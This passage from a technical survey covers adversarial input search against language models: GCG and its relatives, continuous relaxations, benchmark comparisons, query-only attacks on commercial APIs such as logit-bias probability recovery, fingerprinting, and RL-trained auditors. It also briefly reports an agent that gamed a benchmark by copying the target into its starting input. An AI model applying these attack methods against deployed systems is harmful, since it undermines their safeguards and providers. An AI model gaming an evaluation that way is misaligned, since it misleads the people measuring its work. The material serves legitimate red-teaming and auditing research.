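2. At each position, list the 256 tokens with the largest estimated improvement. This makes 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible replacements.
3. Make 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
4. Run the model on all the copies and keep the one with the lowest loss.

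Akar ran 250 such steps. In each step the search tests at most a tenth of the listed replacements, and it changes one token.

| | AutoPrompt | ARCA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient taken at | the current token | random tokens, then averaged | the current token, for all positions at once |
| Position to change | one position at a time | each position in order | any position, decided by the exact loss |
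| Candidates tested | the top $k$ at that position | the top $k$ at that position | a random sample from the top $k$ of every position |

GCG and AutoPrompt use the same first-order estimate but differ in which replacements they test. Suppose that the fifth token of an input is already good, but the twelfth makes the target output unlikely. When AutoPrompt or ARCA reaches the fifth position, it can only choose among replacements for the fifth token. GCG tests changes at all positions in the same batch, so it can choose a replacement for the twelfth token instead. GCG also samples its candidates at random, so a token ranked 200th is as likely to be tested as one ranked first, which makes sense if the ranking is rough.

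None of the three rules requires the chosen token to give a lower loss than the token it replaces. ARCA picks the best candidate in its shortlist and GCG the best in its batch, so if every candidate is worse than the current input, the loss goes up. This can help a search leave an input that no single replacement improves, but the last input may not be the best one found.

#### What a step costs

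Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, count computation in FLOPs (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). For a model with $N$ parameters outside its embedding tables and a text of $L$ tokens, input and output together, they put a forward pass at $2NL$ and a backward pass at $4NL$. A gradient needs both, so it costs $6NL$. A GCG step with 512 candidates then costs

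$$6NL + 512 \times 2NL = 1{,}030\,NL.$$

The gradient accounts for less than 1% of this, and testing candidates accounts for the rest. One replacement by ARCA, with 32 gradients and 32 candidates, takes 192 + 64 = 256 $NL$, three quarters of it for gradients. One replacement by AutoPrompt takes 6 + 64 = 70 $NL$.

On a model with 7 billion such parameters and a text of 25 tokens, a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs pays for about 555 GCG steps, in which the search tests some 284,000 candidates. For the same budget AutoPrompt can test about 261,000 candidates, and ARCA only 71,000. ARCA's shortlists therefore have to be considerably better to make up for the smaller number of tests. (These figures take the settings above as given. A different number of gradients or candidates would change them.)

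#### Forcing a string and changing the behaviour

In Akar's experiment, GCG with the German string produced German replies to 11 of 30 prompts on Google's Gemma-2-2B and 25 of 30 on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. A program detected the language of each reply, so the score measures the behaviour the string was meant to produce. Akar notes that another German phrase might have worked better.

Akar then kept the search and changed the loss. Adding a steering vector, a direction associated with German text, to the model's internal activations makes it answer in German. The new loss measures how far the activations produced by the suffix are from those produced by adding the vector. With this loss, 26 of 30 replies from Gemma-2-2B and 29 of 30 from Qwen3-1.7B were in German. The candidates and the number of steps were the same as before, so the search could already find suitable inputs, but the fixed string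 had represented the behaviour poorly.

Suffixes with about the same loss can also differ in how often they work on new prompts. Akar searched for one suffix that would work on many prompts, and found that the loss hardly changed after the first 100 steps. In some runs, a larger language model rewrote the half-finished suffix as readable text at step 125 before GCG continued. With the rewrite, Gemma-2-2B answered 29 of 30 new prompts in German, compared with 22 without it, although the final loss was about the same. The size of the gain is uncertain because the experiment used a fixed seed and only 30 prompts.

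### Searching between the tokens

The searches so far jump from one real token to another. A continuous relaxation lets the input take values in between. At each position, it replaces the token with a weighted mixture of embeddings,

$$\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} w_v e_v, \qquad w_v \ge 0, \quad \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} w_v = 1.$$

The weights can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works, and it adjusts all positions at once. Each step takes one gradient computation, or 6 $NL$, so about 170 steps use as much compute as one GCG step with 512 candidates.

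The result of the search is difficult to convert back to text. Suppose the search ends with a weight of 0.6 on one token and 0.4 on another, and the model gives the target a probability of 0.8 after this mixture. No text corresponds to the mixture, so the method has to pick the heavier token. With that token alone, the target might have a probability of 0.02, which would raise the loss from 0.22 to 3.91. This increase can't be seen in the relaxed loss during descent. The relaxations differ mainly in how they try to prevent the increase.

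GBDA, which Guo and colleagues published in 2021 as an attack on text classifiers, treats the weights as probabilities and maximises the average objective over inputs drawn from them. Drawing a token is discrete and has no gradient, so GBDA uses a substitute called Gumbel-softmax. This adds random noise to each token's score and converts the scores into a mixture, ideally dominated by one token. At the end, GBDA takes the most probable token at each position.

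One weakness of GBDA is that each position has its own distribution. If "Ohio senator" and "Texas governor" both worked as inputs but the mixed pairs didn't, GBDA could not represent only the two that worked. With equal weights on both words at each position, half of the draws would be mixed pairs. Jones and colleagues gave GBDA eight parallel starts per run and tried six learning rates, but it still stayed at or below 5% on the senators.

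PEZ (Wen and colleagues, 2023) computes the loss on real tokens at every step. As Akar describes it, the method keeps a continuous vector for each position, finds the nearest real token, computes the gradient at that token, and uses the gradient to move the continuous vector. If a move is too small to change the nearest token, the next gradient is the same and pushes the vector further in the same direction, until another token becomes the nearest. PEZ chooses the new token only by how close its embedding is, and doesn't test alternatives before switching.

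Projected gradient descent updates the mixture weights directly. Each step can make some weights negative or make their sum differ from 1, so the method then moves the weights to the nearest valid set.

#### Recovering the exact input

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) applies a newer relaxation to a stricter task, which is to recover the exact input a model was given from its output. Finding a different input that produces the same output counts as a failure. The paper's algorithm, SODA, gives each token at each position a score and turns the scores into mixture weights with a softmax at a temperature of 0.05, so small differences in score become large differences in weight.

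After every step, SODA also takes the highest-scoring token at each position, runs the model on this real text, and stops if the loss is practically zero. It can therefore find a solution when the mixture passes near it, even if the mixture hasn't settled. Every score shrinks by 10% per step, so a score that the gradient stops reinforcing falls to about a third of its value within ten steps. SODA clears the memory of its optimizer, Adam, every 50 steps and restarts from random scores every 1,500 steps.

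Skapars and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens, mostly with a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. With access to the model's full output for the next token, SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly, compared with 14.1% for PEZ, 11.8% for GCG and 10.1% for ARCA. GCG and ARCA were limited to a similar running time. The mixture by itself contributes little, since a version without the shrinking, the resets and a small change to Adam recovered 23.4%, about the same as the 24.6% for a plain search over embeddings. Removing only the shrinking reduced SODA's recovery rate to 20%.

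These results don't carry over directly to eliciting a name. The full output for one token contains about 50,000 numbers, and nearly always, only the right input matches them all. When the search had only 25 tokens of output text to work from, SODA's rate fell to 3.6%, and GCG (1.7%) and ARCA (1.6%) moved ahead of PEZ (0.9%). Many inputs can lead to the same text, so a search may well have produced the required output and still have counted as a failure.

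In this text-only setting, Skapars and colleagues use a loss that suits greedy decoding better than log-probability does. For each target token, it subtracts the target token's probability from that of the model's top choice, then adds up the differences. Each difference is zero when the target token ranks first, so the search gains nothing by making that token more probable.

Akar's soft suffixes are free vectors that gradient descent adjusts directly. They need not be mixtures of real embeddings, and a user could not type them. Akar uses them to estimate how well the activation-matching objective can be met without the restriction to real tokens. In the German task, this restriction seems to make little difference. Adding the steering vector produced German replies for 27 of 30 prompts on Gemma-2-2B, one more than the discrete suffixes did.

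### Random targets at equal compute

By 2026 researchers had published dozens of variants of these methods, usually tested on different models and with different amounts of computation. Panfilov and colleagues compared 33 of them on a task that removes most differences other than the method itself. Each method searches for a 15-token suffix, with no request in front of it, that makes the model output 10 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Each run may use 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Random tokens have no meaning that a method could exploit, so the result depends on how well the method reduces the loss. The researchers also removed parts of the methods designed for other purposes, such as fluency terms and judges.

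A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, also wrote new optimizers. It could read the code and results of the earlier methods. In each of 100 rounds, it wrote a new version, tested it on five random targets and looked at the results before trying again. It used three of the five target models in turn: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. For a fairer comparison, Optuna, an automatic tuning program, tried 100 settings for each of the 25 best earlier methods, but only on Qwen-2.5-7B.

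The table gives the mean loss on random targets that neither the agent nor the tuning program had seen. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B were also new to both.

| Optimizer | on Qwen-2.5-7B | on Llama-2-7B | on Gemma-7B | on Gemma-2-2B | on Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| Agent-written, version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
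| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| Projected gradient descent | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ARCA | 12.26 | 9.51 | 3.75 | 1.28 | 8.72 | 7.11 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 | 9.24 |

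The paper defines the loss as a sum over the target tokens, but the figures look like averages per token. Qwen-2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and a model that gave them all the same probability would have a loss of ln 150,000 ≈ 11.9 on each target token, or 119 on ten. The weak methods score around 12, close to the per-token figure. On this reading, GCG's average of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% per target token, which is far too low to force the string reliably. Version 82 reaches about 76% per token on Qwen-2.5-7B, which gives a loss of 2.7 over all ten tokens. A total below 0.69 would guarantee success under greedy decoding, but many individual targets probably succeed anyway. The comparison ranks methods by loss and doesn't count exact reproductions.

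The agent-written methods have the lowest average but aren't the best on every model. Tuned GCG is best on Llama-2-7B, one of the models the agent worked on, and untuned ADC is best on Gemma-2-2B. The clearest evidence that the agent's methods generalise comes from Llama-3-8B, where version 53 reaches 0.40 and the best tuned earlier method reaches 2.01.

The comparison is uneven because the agent had access to three models and the tuning program to only one, which hurt some methods. After tuning, ADC improved from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen-2.5-7B but worsened from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2-7B. The agent also depended on the earlier work. Its best loss on the Qwen training targets was 0.12 when it had the whole library, but 2.12 when it started with only GCG and an internet connection. Panfilov and colleagues describe most of its progress as recombination and tuning.

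The agent built version 82 on ADC, a relaxation that starts with a mixture of many tokens at each position and gradually forces it towards a single one. It changed how gradients pass through some of the model's layers and how the losses of parallel runs are combined. So a relaxation leads the ranking, while GBDA and PEZ, with averages around 11, are hardly better than guessing. Projected gradient descent is level with GCG. Worse results after converting mixtures back to real tokens are therefore a problem of particular methods, and a search that narrows its mixtures gradually can apparently avoid much of it.

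The same table qualifies the result of the senators experiment. ARCA has a lower average loss than AutoPrompt, but only because of the two Gemma models. AutoPrompt has the lower loss on the other three. Averaging 32 gradients gave a clear advantage when both methods had the same number of passes, but it may not justify the computation it uses when both have the same compute budget. The tasks also differ, since a senator's name follows naturally from many inputs and a random string from almost none. GCG beats AutoPrompt on all five models using the same kind of gradient, so its rule for choosing and sampling candidates seems to be a more dependable improvement than averaging gradients.

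REINFORCE-GCG, the method that Geisler and colleagues built around sampled replies, ranks near the bottom, with an average loss of about 16. Its reward in this version was the share of target tokens that a sampled reply got right. Replies almost never match random tokens, so the reward gave the search little information. A low rank here doesn't show how a method would do on the task it was made for. One agent, based on GPT-5.5, bypassed the search by copying the target into the starting input, and the researchers left this version out of the main comparison.

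### A fixed phrase at equal compute

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested 14 optimizers with ordinary text as the target, a fixed opening phrase after each of 15 requests from a safety test set. They used four open models of 8 to 26 billion parameters and three seeds per request. They limited each run to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, roughly what the original GCG uses on these models. Each optimizer's score is its average rank by loss, with 1 the best.

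PAL had the best mean rank, about 3, followed by MAC at about 3.5 and GCG at about 4.5. PAL and MAC are versions of GCG. MAC carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, so that one misleading gradient has less influence, and PAL makes small changes to how candidates are sampled. GBDA, PEZ and the methods based on beam search were far behind, and HotFlip was last. Under the statistical test used in the comparison, two methods differ reliably if their mean ranks are more than 1.48 apart, so the difference from GCG is reliable for PAL but not for MAC.

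Mean ranks don't show how much the losses differ, and some of the weaker methods stopped on their own after using less than a tenth of the permitted computation. Ben-Tov and Sharif also did not tune the optimizers for each model. In the random-token comparison, tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, below untuned MAC's 3.85, so a gap of one rank could easily be due to settings. PAL and MAC still ranked highest at smaller budgets, and the order was much the same when the researchers repeated the test on embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search engines.

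The ranking also includes RAL, a copy of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers to test what the gradient contributes. RAL's shortlists are therefore arbitrary, and only the exact test of each candidate guides its search. Its mean rank was about 5, which was about two ranks worse than PAL's, a reliable difference, but still about level with GCG's. This is consistent with the fact that nearly all the computation in a GCG step goes into testing candidates.

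By contrast, methods without gradients did badly on random targets. Their average losses in the comparison by Panfilov and colleagues ranged from 10.5 to 15.7, although RAL wasn't among them. This is probably because a model already gives an ordinary phrase some probability, so a random replacement in the input often makes the phrase slightly more likely, but very rarely does this for a string of random tokens.

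## Searching with queries alone

RAL needs no gradients, but it ranks candidates by the probability the target model gives to the target output. A commercial service may return neither gradients nor probabilities. In that case, a searcher can find an input on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one, or try to learn from the closed model's replies.

### Transfer from an open model

In the simplest version, the whole search runs on an open model and the closed model receives only the finished input. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token inputs that GPT-2 completes with two-token toxic comments and gave them to davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. GPT-3 produced the same first token for half of the inputs and something toxic for a fifth, so it reproduced the full comment for at most half of them, and probably for far fewer. For some of the other inputs, it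 made the same kind of statement as GPT-2 in different words. Such a result is useful to an auditor looking for a type of behaviour, but it is a failure if the goal is an exact string.

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, ran a larger test with harmless targets. For each of 41 relations, such as "place of birth", they used AutoPrompt to find a five-token input that makes a model complete facts of that kind, such as the city where Dante was born. They then tried the inputs on 15 models of three designs: BERT and its relatives fill in missing words, GPT-2 continues a text, and models like T5 turn one text into another. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct.

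| Inputs found with | on BERT-base | on GPT-2 medium | on T5-large | Average over 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.1% | 14.4% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 18.0% | 18.6% | 28.9% | 18.9% |
| T5-large | 20.8% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 18.9% |
| BERT-base and T5-large | 41.1% | 16.3% | 44.5% | 29.5% |

Even when the average includes BERT-base itself, the inputs found with BERT-base do no better than always giving the most common answer for each relation, which would score 26.9%. Inputs usually transferred better between two sizes of the same model than between models of different designs.

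For the last row, BERT-base proposed the replacement tokens and T5-large picked the best one. This pairing gave the highest average, and its inputs did better on T5-large than those T5-large had found alone. They also contained more real English words than the inputs either model found separately. But pairing T5-large with GPT-2 medium averaged only 16.0%, worse than either model alone, and Rakotonirina and colleagues call the procedure brittle.

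*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found much better transfer. It searched for unintelligible inputs that have the same effect as an ordinary prompt. The researchers took 100 such inputs found using Vicuna, an open chat model, and tested them on other open and commercial models. GPT-4 rated how well each reply answered the original prompt. On every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the inputs earned the top rating. The search started from prompts written by GPT-4, so the inputs may still have contained meaningful fragments. The rating also did not require the reply to use specific wording.

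Transfer can fail completely when the target is an exact string. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues ran GCG on one open model and tested the resulting prompts on another, using fixed strings from a safety test set as targets. The success rate was zero for all four pairs of models they tried, including the two that combined different sizes of Vicuna. A model produces an exact string only if each token ranks first at its step, so a small difference between models at any one token is enough to prevent a match.

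*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes more generally that inputs made of data, such as text, can transfer between models, whereas changes to a model's internal representations cannot unless the two models arrange their representations in a similar way. The soft suffixes of the previous section fit this distinction, because two models may use embeddings of different lengths, and even if the lengths match, there is no reason for the same list of numbers to mean the same thing in both. However, the distinction doesn't predict when text will transfer.

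### Letting the target model choose

Hayase and colleagues improve on plain transfer by consulting the target model during the search. In a GCG step, only the shortlisting needs gradients, so a proxy model can do that part while the target model picks the best candidate. Their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), keeps a list of the best inputs found so far and repeats these steps:

1. Take the best input on the list that the search has not yet explored.
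2. Make 8,192 variants, each with one random token replaced.
3. Compute the token-forcing loss of every variant on the proxy model, and keep the 32 best.
4. Ask the target model for the loss of these 32.
5. Add those that beat the worst entry on the list, which holds 128 inputs, and drop the entries they displace.

This version uses the proxy model to compute the actual loss of each variant, without using its gradients. This takes more computation but no queries to the target model. The two models' roles resemble those in the method of Rakotonirina and colleagues, except that here the second model has to produce the output.

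With the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna as proxy and the 7-billion-parameter one as target, plain transfer never produced the required string, while the search with queries succeeded for 38.8% of the strings. When the smaller model served as its own proxy, the rate was 79.1%. A poor proxy therefore lowers the success rate considerably even though the target model determines the final choice, presumably because useful replacements never reach the shortlist.

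#### What the queries cost

Hayase and colleagues also tested GCQ on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a commercial OpenAI model, using Mistral 7B as the proxy. They used 574 target strings, inputs of 20 tokens and a limit of one dollar per target. The search found inputs that produced 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The experiment cost about 80 dollars in total. Their tests on open models, where queries were free, allowed up to 500 steps of 512 candidates each. They estimate that this is nearly 400 times the number of queries in the commercial test, which implies that the commercial test scored about 650 candidates per target.

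The search succeeded for 97.9% of the strings of up to 20 tokens and much less often for longer ones. Hayase and colleagues then repeated the search for 39 longer strings on which it had failed, using 40-token inputs and a limit of two dollars. It succeeded for all 39, at an average cost of 41 cents.

These rates are not comparable with ARCA's, because GCQ's inputs may share tokens with the target string. The search started from an input that repeated the target as often as would fit, which ARCA's rule against shared tokens would have excluded. For 28% of the strings, this starting input worked without any search. When Hayase and colleagues started from random tokens instead, only 2 of the first 20 strings succeeded. Much of GCQ's work was therefore adjusting repetitive inputs that didn't quite work. The 2 in 20 figure is probably more relevant to an auditor who wants to know what GPT-3.5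 associates with a name, though the sample is small.

The input must also produce the same tokens when it is sent as text. A search may find the tokens "abc" and "def", but the service's tokenizer may split the string "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef", which the search never tested. GCQ avoids this by converting each candidate to text and back to tokens before scoring it. It does the same with the proxy model's tokenizer, since no large open model used OpenAI's tokenizer. Even then, only about 90% of the successful inputs worked on a second try, because OpenAI's model returned slightly different probabilities for identical requests.

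### Reading probabilities through an interface

GCQ needs the probability of a particular string, which a service may not report directly. Until about September 2023, OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of tokens in the input, so a searcher could append the target output to the input and calculate its loss. After OpenAI removed this feature, the interface still listed the five most probable tokens at each step of the reply, but a target token with a probability of one in a thousand would rarely be among them.

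Hayase and colleagues got around this with another feature, which let users add a bias $b$ to the score of any token before the model turned its scores into probabilities. A large enough bias lifts the target token into the top five. If the interface then reports a probability of $\tilde{p}$, the true probability is

$$p = \frac{\tilde{p}}{e^{b}(1 - \tilde{p}) + \tilde{p}}.$$

For instance, a bias of 6.9 multiplies a token's odds by about 1,000. If the token's reported probability is then 0.5, its true probability is about 0.001.

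The interface accepted only one bias setting per reply, so each target token needed its own query, with the earlier target tokens appended to the input. Scoring a 10-token target after a 20-token input therefore takes 255 tokens, 200 for the repeated input and 55 for the target, whereas a single pass would take 30. GCQ avoids some of these queries by discarding a candidate once its running total exceeds the worst loss on the list, since each further target token can only add to the loss. This made the searches about 30% cheaper.

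In March 2024 OpenAI changed the interface so that the bias no longer affected the reported probabilities. A slower method, which Morris and colleagues had published in 2023, still worked as of May 2024. The searcher raises the bias on a token until the model chooses it first. The bias needed equals the difference in log-probability between that token and the model's original first choice. If that bias lies within a range of 20, halving the range ten times locates it to within 0.02. This takes about ten queries per target token, or 100 for a single candidate and a 10-token target. A provider's change to one feature can therefore multiply the number of queries a search needs by ten, even if the model stays the same.

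### Random search, evolution and learned estimates

When no suitable proxy model exists, the simplest search replaces a random token, queries the target model for the new loss, and keeps the change if the loss fell. Hayase and colleagues argue that doing without gradients hurts the search less than one might expect, because the gradient in GCG is a weak signal. To choose positions better, they first try one random replacement at every position, then try many more tokens at the position where the loss fell the most.

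On the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, this halved the number of loss queries that GCG needed for a given success rate when gradients were available. Without gradients, it still beat the original GCG by about 30%. RAL, the best gradient-free method in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, provides similar evidence. Both tests used ordinary phrases as targets and gave the search full access to the loss, so we can infer little from them about rare strings or stricter interfaces.

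Evolutionary search keeps a population of inputs. In each generation it discards the worst, combines parts of the better ones and changes some words at random. Combining inputs can join two good halves that single-token replacements would have to build one token at a time, but the halves may not work together. Hayase and colleagues adapted AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm from research on safety training, to require exact strings. It succeeded for 1 of 574 strings in one mode and none in the other, even though its inputs had about 70 tokens. They used its default settings, which were chosen for a much looser goal, so this is weak evidence against evolutionary search in general.

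All of these methods choose the next candidate more or less blindly and only learn its value afterwards. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) also tried Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the losses measured so far and uses it to predict the loss of inputs that the search has not tried. The prediction comes with a margin of uncertainty. A common rule is to query the input with the highest expected improvement over the best loss so far,

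$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; L_{\text{best}} - L(x)\right)\right].$$

Suppose the best loss so far is 5.2. Input A has a predicted loss of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and input B has a predicted loss of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is about 0.20 for A and 0.66 for B. The search therefore queries B, which will probably be worse than A but might be much better.

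This is useful when only a limited number of queries is practical, but the statistical model has to learn how the loss depends on the input from a few hundred or thousand examples. In the smallest GPT-2, an embedding has 768 numbers, so an input of 20 tokens has more than 15,000. The paper therefore uses a variant of Bayesian optimisation for high-dimensional problems. It also tests Square Attack, a random search from image classification that changes a few coordinates at a time and needs only the value of the loss.

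### When only text comes back

Without token probabilities, a searcher needs many queries to tell an input that produces the target output once in a thousand replies from one that produces it once in a million. With 32 replies to each, there is a 97% chance of seeing no success from either. The better input needs about 700 replies for an even chance of at least one success. If the service decodes greedily, repetition doesn't help, because each input returns the same failing reply every time.

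Almost every candidate in a search is like these two, or worse, so the search is back to the flat score of exact match.

Partial credit sometimes helps. If the target is "Rick Scott", a searcher can count how often the reply begins with "Rick". But it takes roughly 400 replies to tell reliably whether a replacement raised this share from 5% to 10%. Testing 32 candidates would then take 12,800 queries for one step, whereas GCQ would score each candidate once. If the model almost never uses the target's first token, the count is zero again.

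Jones and colleagues list auditing through an interface alone as an open problem, and Hayase and colleagues leave the case without log-probabilities to future work. Transfer is still possible, because checking a finished input requires only the model's text output, and a searcher can check hundreds of inputs. CALM avoids the problem by using reinforcement learning, and its target set of 100 names makes the first successes less rare.

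### Identifying a model by failed transfer

TRAP, Gubri and colleagues' method for detecting which model is behind an application, relies on a suffix optimized for one model not working on others. The developer runs GCG on its own model, called the reference model, to find a suffix that makes it answer a request for a random four-digit number with a number chosen in advance. The suffix should be noise to a different model, which should output the chosen number about once in 10,000 times.

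At first, GCG found suffixes that spelled out the answer, so other models could give it too. For the number 314, the suffixes contained the digits, parts of the English words, parts of the Roman numeral, or the French "quatorze". TRAP therefore removes digits and 445 number-related words from the candidates at every step. Banning digits alone was not enough. One suffix found on Llama-2-7B-chat for the target 4713 contained fragments such as "forty", "seven" and "XIII", and it also made Guanaco-13B, which was not used in the search, consistently answer 4713. For suffixes found on Llama-2-7B-chat, other models gave the chosen number 3.82% of the time without a filter, 1.35% with digits banned and 0.13% with the full filter.

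This suggests that transfer is so uneven partly because a suffix with a readable message works on any model that can read it, while one without readable clues depends on peculiarities of the model it came from. That would also explain why the more general inputs of Rakotonirina and colleagues contained more English words. TRAP searches for 1,500 steps, rather than GCG's original 500, to fit the suffix as closely as possible to the reference model.

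Gubri and colleagues made 100 suffixes for each setting and collected ten replies to each suffix. A reply with the chosen number counts as a true positive if it comes from the reference model and a false positive if it comes from a different model.

| Reference model | Digits | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 3 | 99.3% | 0.83% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 | 95.2% | 0.20% |
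| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5 | 76.8% | 0.001% |
| Guanaco-7B | 3 | 100% | 0.81% |
| Guanaco-7B | 4 | 100% | 0.01% |
| Guanaco-7B | 5 | 96.0% | 0.001% |
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 96.0% | 0.10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 4 | 97.0% | 0.01% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 75.5% | 0.001% |

Longer numbers are harder to force but less likely to come up by accident. However, the lowest false positive rates are assumptions. The paper reports the observed rate or the rate expected from chance, whichever is higher, and 0.001% is the chance of guessing five digits. With 1,000 replies per model, the experiment could not have measured a rate that low.

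The chance that a match is correct also depends on how likely the application was to use the model before the test. Suppose 1 in 100 of the applications a developer tests uses its model, and the test has the four-digit rates for Llama-2-7B-chat. An application that matches then has an 83% chance of using the model. A second match with a different suffix would raise this above 99.9%, if the two tests' errors are independent.

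A miss is harder to interpret because the operator controls the settings. At temperatures below 1 (temperature controls the randomness of sampling), the four-digit suffixes for Llama-2-7B-chat still worked at least 81% of the time, and changes to top-p sampling never brought the rate below 90%. Some system prompts reduced the success rate much more. An operator could also reject inputs that look like gibberish.

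A suffix found on a 7-billion-parameter model never worked on the 13-billion version from the same family. This specificity is a drawback if the suspect has fine-tuned the stolen model. According to *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), TRAP can identify only the reference model, whereas ProFLingo, a related method (Jin et al., 2024), also recognises more of the models derived from it.

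*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) searches for a suffix that makes the reference model slightly prefer the first of two chosen tokens, instead of forcing it to output a chosen number. Other models will often prefer the second token. A single match is weak evidence, so the method uses many pairs. If an unrelated model chose either token with equal probability, it would match the reference model on all 20 of 20 pairs about once in a million times. A new system prompt could presumably reverse a slight preference easily, so a practical test would have to tolerate a few mismatches.

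Someone without the reference model's weights can't run any of these searches. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from sequences of integers, lists several alternatives that use ordinary queries. LLMmap trains a classifier on a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and model equality testing compares the distribution of a service's replies with that of a known model.

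## Training a model to write the inputs

Training changes an auditor model's weights until the inputs it writes tend to produce the wanted reply, so the model keeps what it learns from one attempt to the next. Most researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded actions.

### The training loop

One round of training goes as follows:

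1. The auditor receives an instruction $z$, such as a request to ask about the senators for Florida.
2. It writes an input one token at a time, drawing each token from its own probabilities.
3. The target model replies to the finished input.
4. A program scores the reply, for instance with 1 if it names a senator and 0 otherwise.
5. The program changes the auditor's weights so that tokens from high-scoring inputs become more probable.

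In the terms of reinforcement learning, the auditor is a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and each token is an action. The REINFORCE identity from earlier in the report gives the direction of the update, now for the auditor's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x, o)] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid z)\right].$$

The right side contains the auditor's probabilities but not the target model's, so sampled replies are enough to estimate it.

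The reward arrives only after the last token, so it doesn't show how much each token contributed. CALM therefore trains a value function, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished input. If it predicts 0.2 after "Arkansas" and 0.5 after "Arkansas senator", the token "senator" gets an advantage of roughly 0.3. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

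These estimates are noisy, and a single large update could ruin the auditor. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that most of this work uses, limits the size of each update. Let $\phi_t$ be the new probability of token $x_t$ divided by its probability when the auditor wrote it, and let $A_t$ be its advantage. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\phi_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\phi_t, 1 - \epsilon, 1 + \epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right],$$

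where "clip" keeps the ratio within the given limits. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing until the auditor has written new inputs.

Nothing so far keeps the inputs readable. The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the auditor with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the auditor as it was before training:

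$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(o) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid z)\big)\right].$$

For a single input, the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$ and the auditor writes a piece of gibberish 1% of the time, while the reference model would write it once in 10¹² attempts. The penalty is then about 1.15, which is more than a reward of 1. If the auditor instead writes, equally often, an ordinary phrase that the reference model would write once in 100,000 attempts, the penalty is only about 0.35, which is less than the reward.

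### Why the auditor repeats itself

Reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few inputs. Suppose inputs A and B always succeed, all others fail, and the auditor writes A 2% of the time and B 1%. A appears in twice as many samples, so its score rises about twice as fast, and its lead grows with every update. The auditor may end up writing A almost always. Its average reward is then close to 1, and returning to B would not increase it.

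In theory the KL penalty prevents this. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(x \mid z) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid z)\, e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

where $R(x)$ is the average reward of input $x$. A and B have equal rewards, so they would keep the proportions they had in the reference model. But this formula describes perfect optimisation, while real training learns only from the inputs it happens to sample. A small $\beta$ also magnifies small differences. At $\beta = 0.05$, an input that succeeds every time gets 7.4 times the weight of one that succeeds 90% of the time. A large $\beta$ keeps the auditor close to a reference model that seldom succeeds.

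Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tested this trade-off with an auditor that tried to elicit toxic text. A higher $\beta$ gave more varied inputs but fewer successes, and no value gave both high variety and many successes. Sampling the auditor's tokens at a higher temperature also increased variety, but much less than their curiosity-driven method did.

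Their method pays the auditor for novelty. It adds two kinds of term to the objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(o) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

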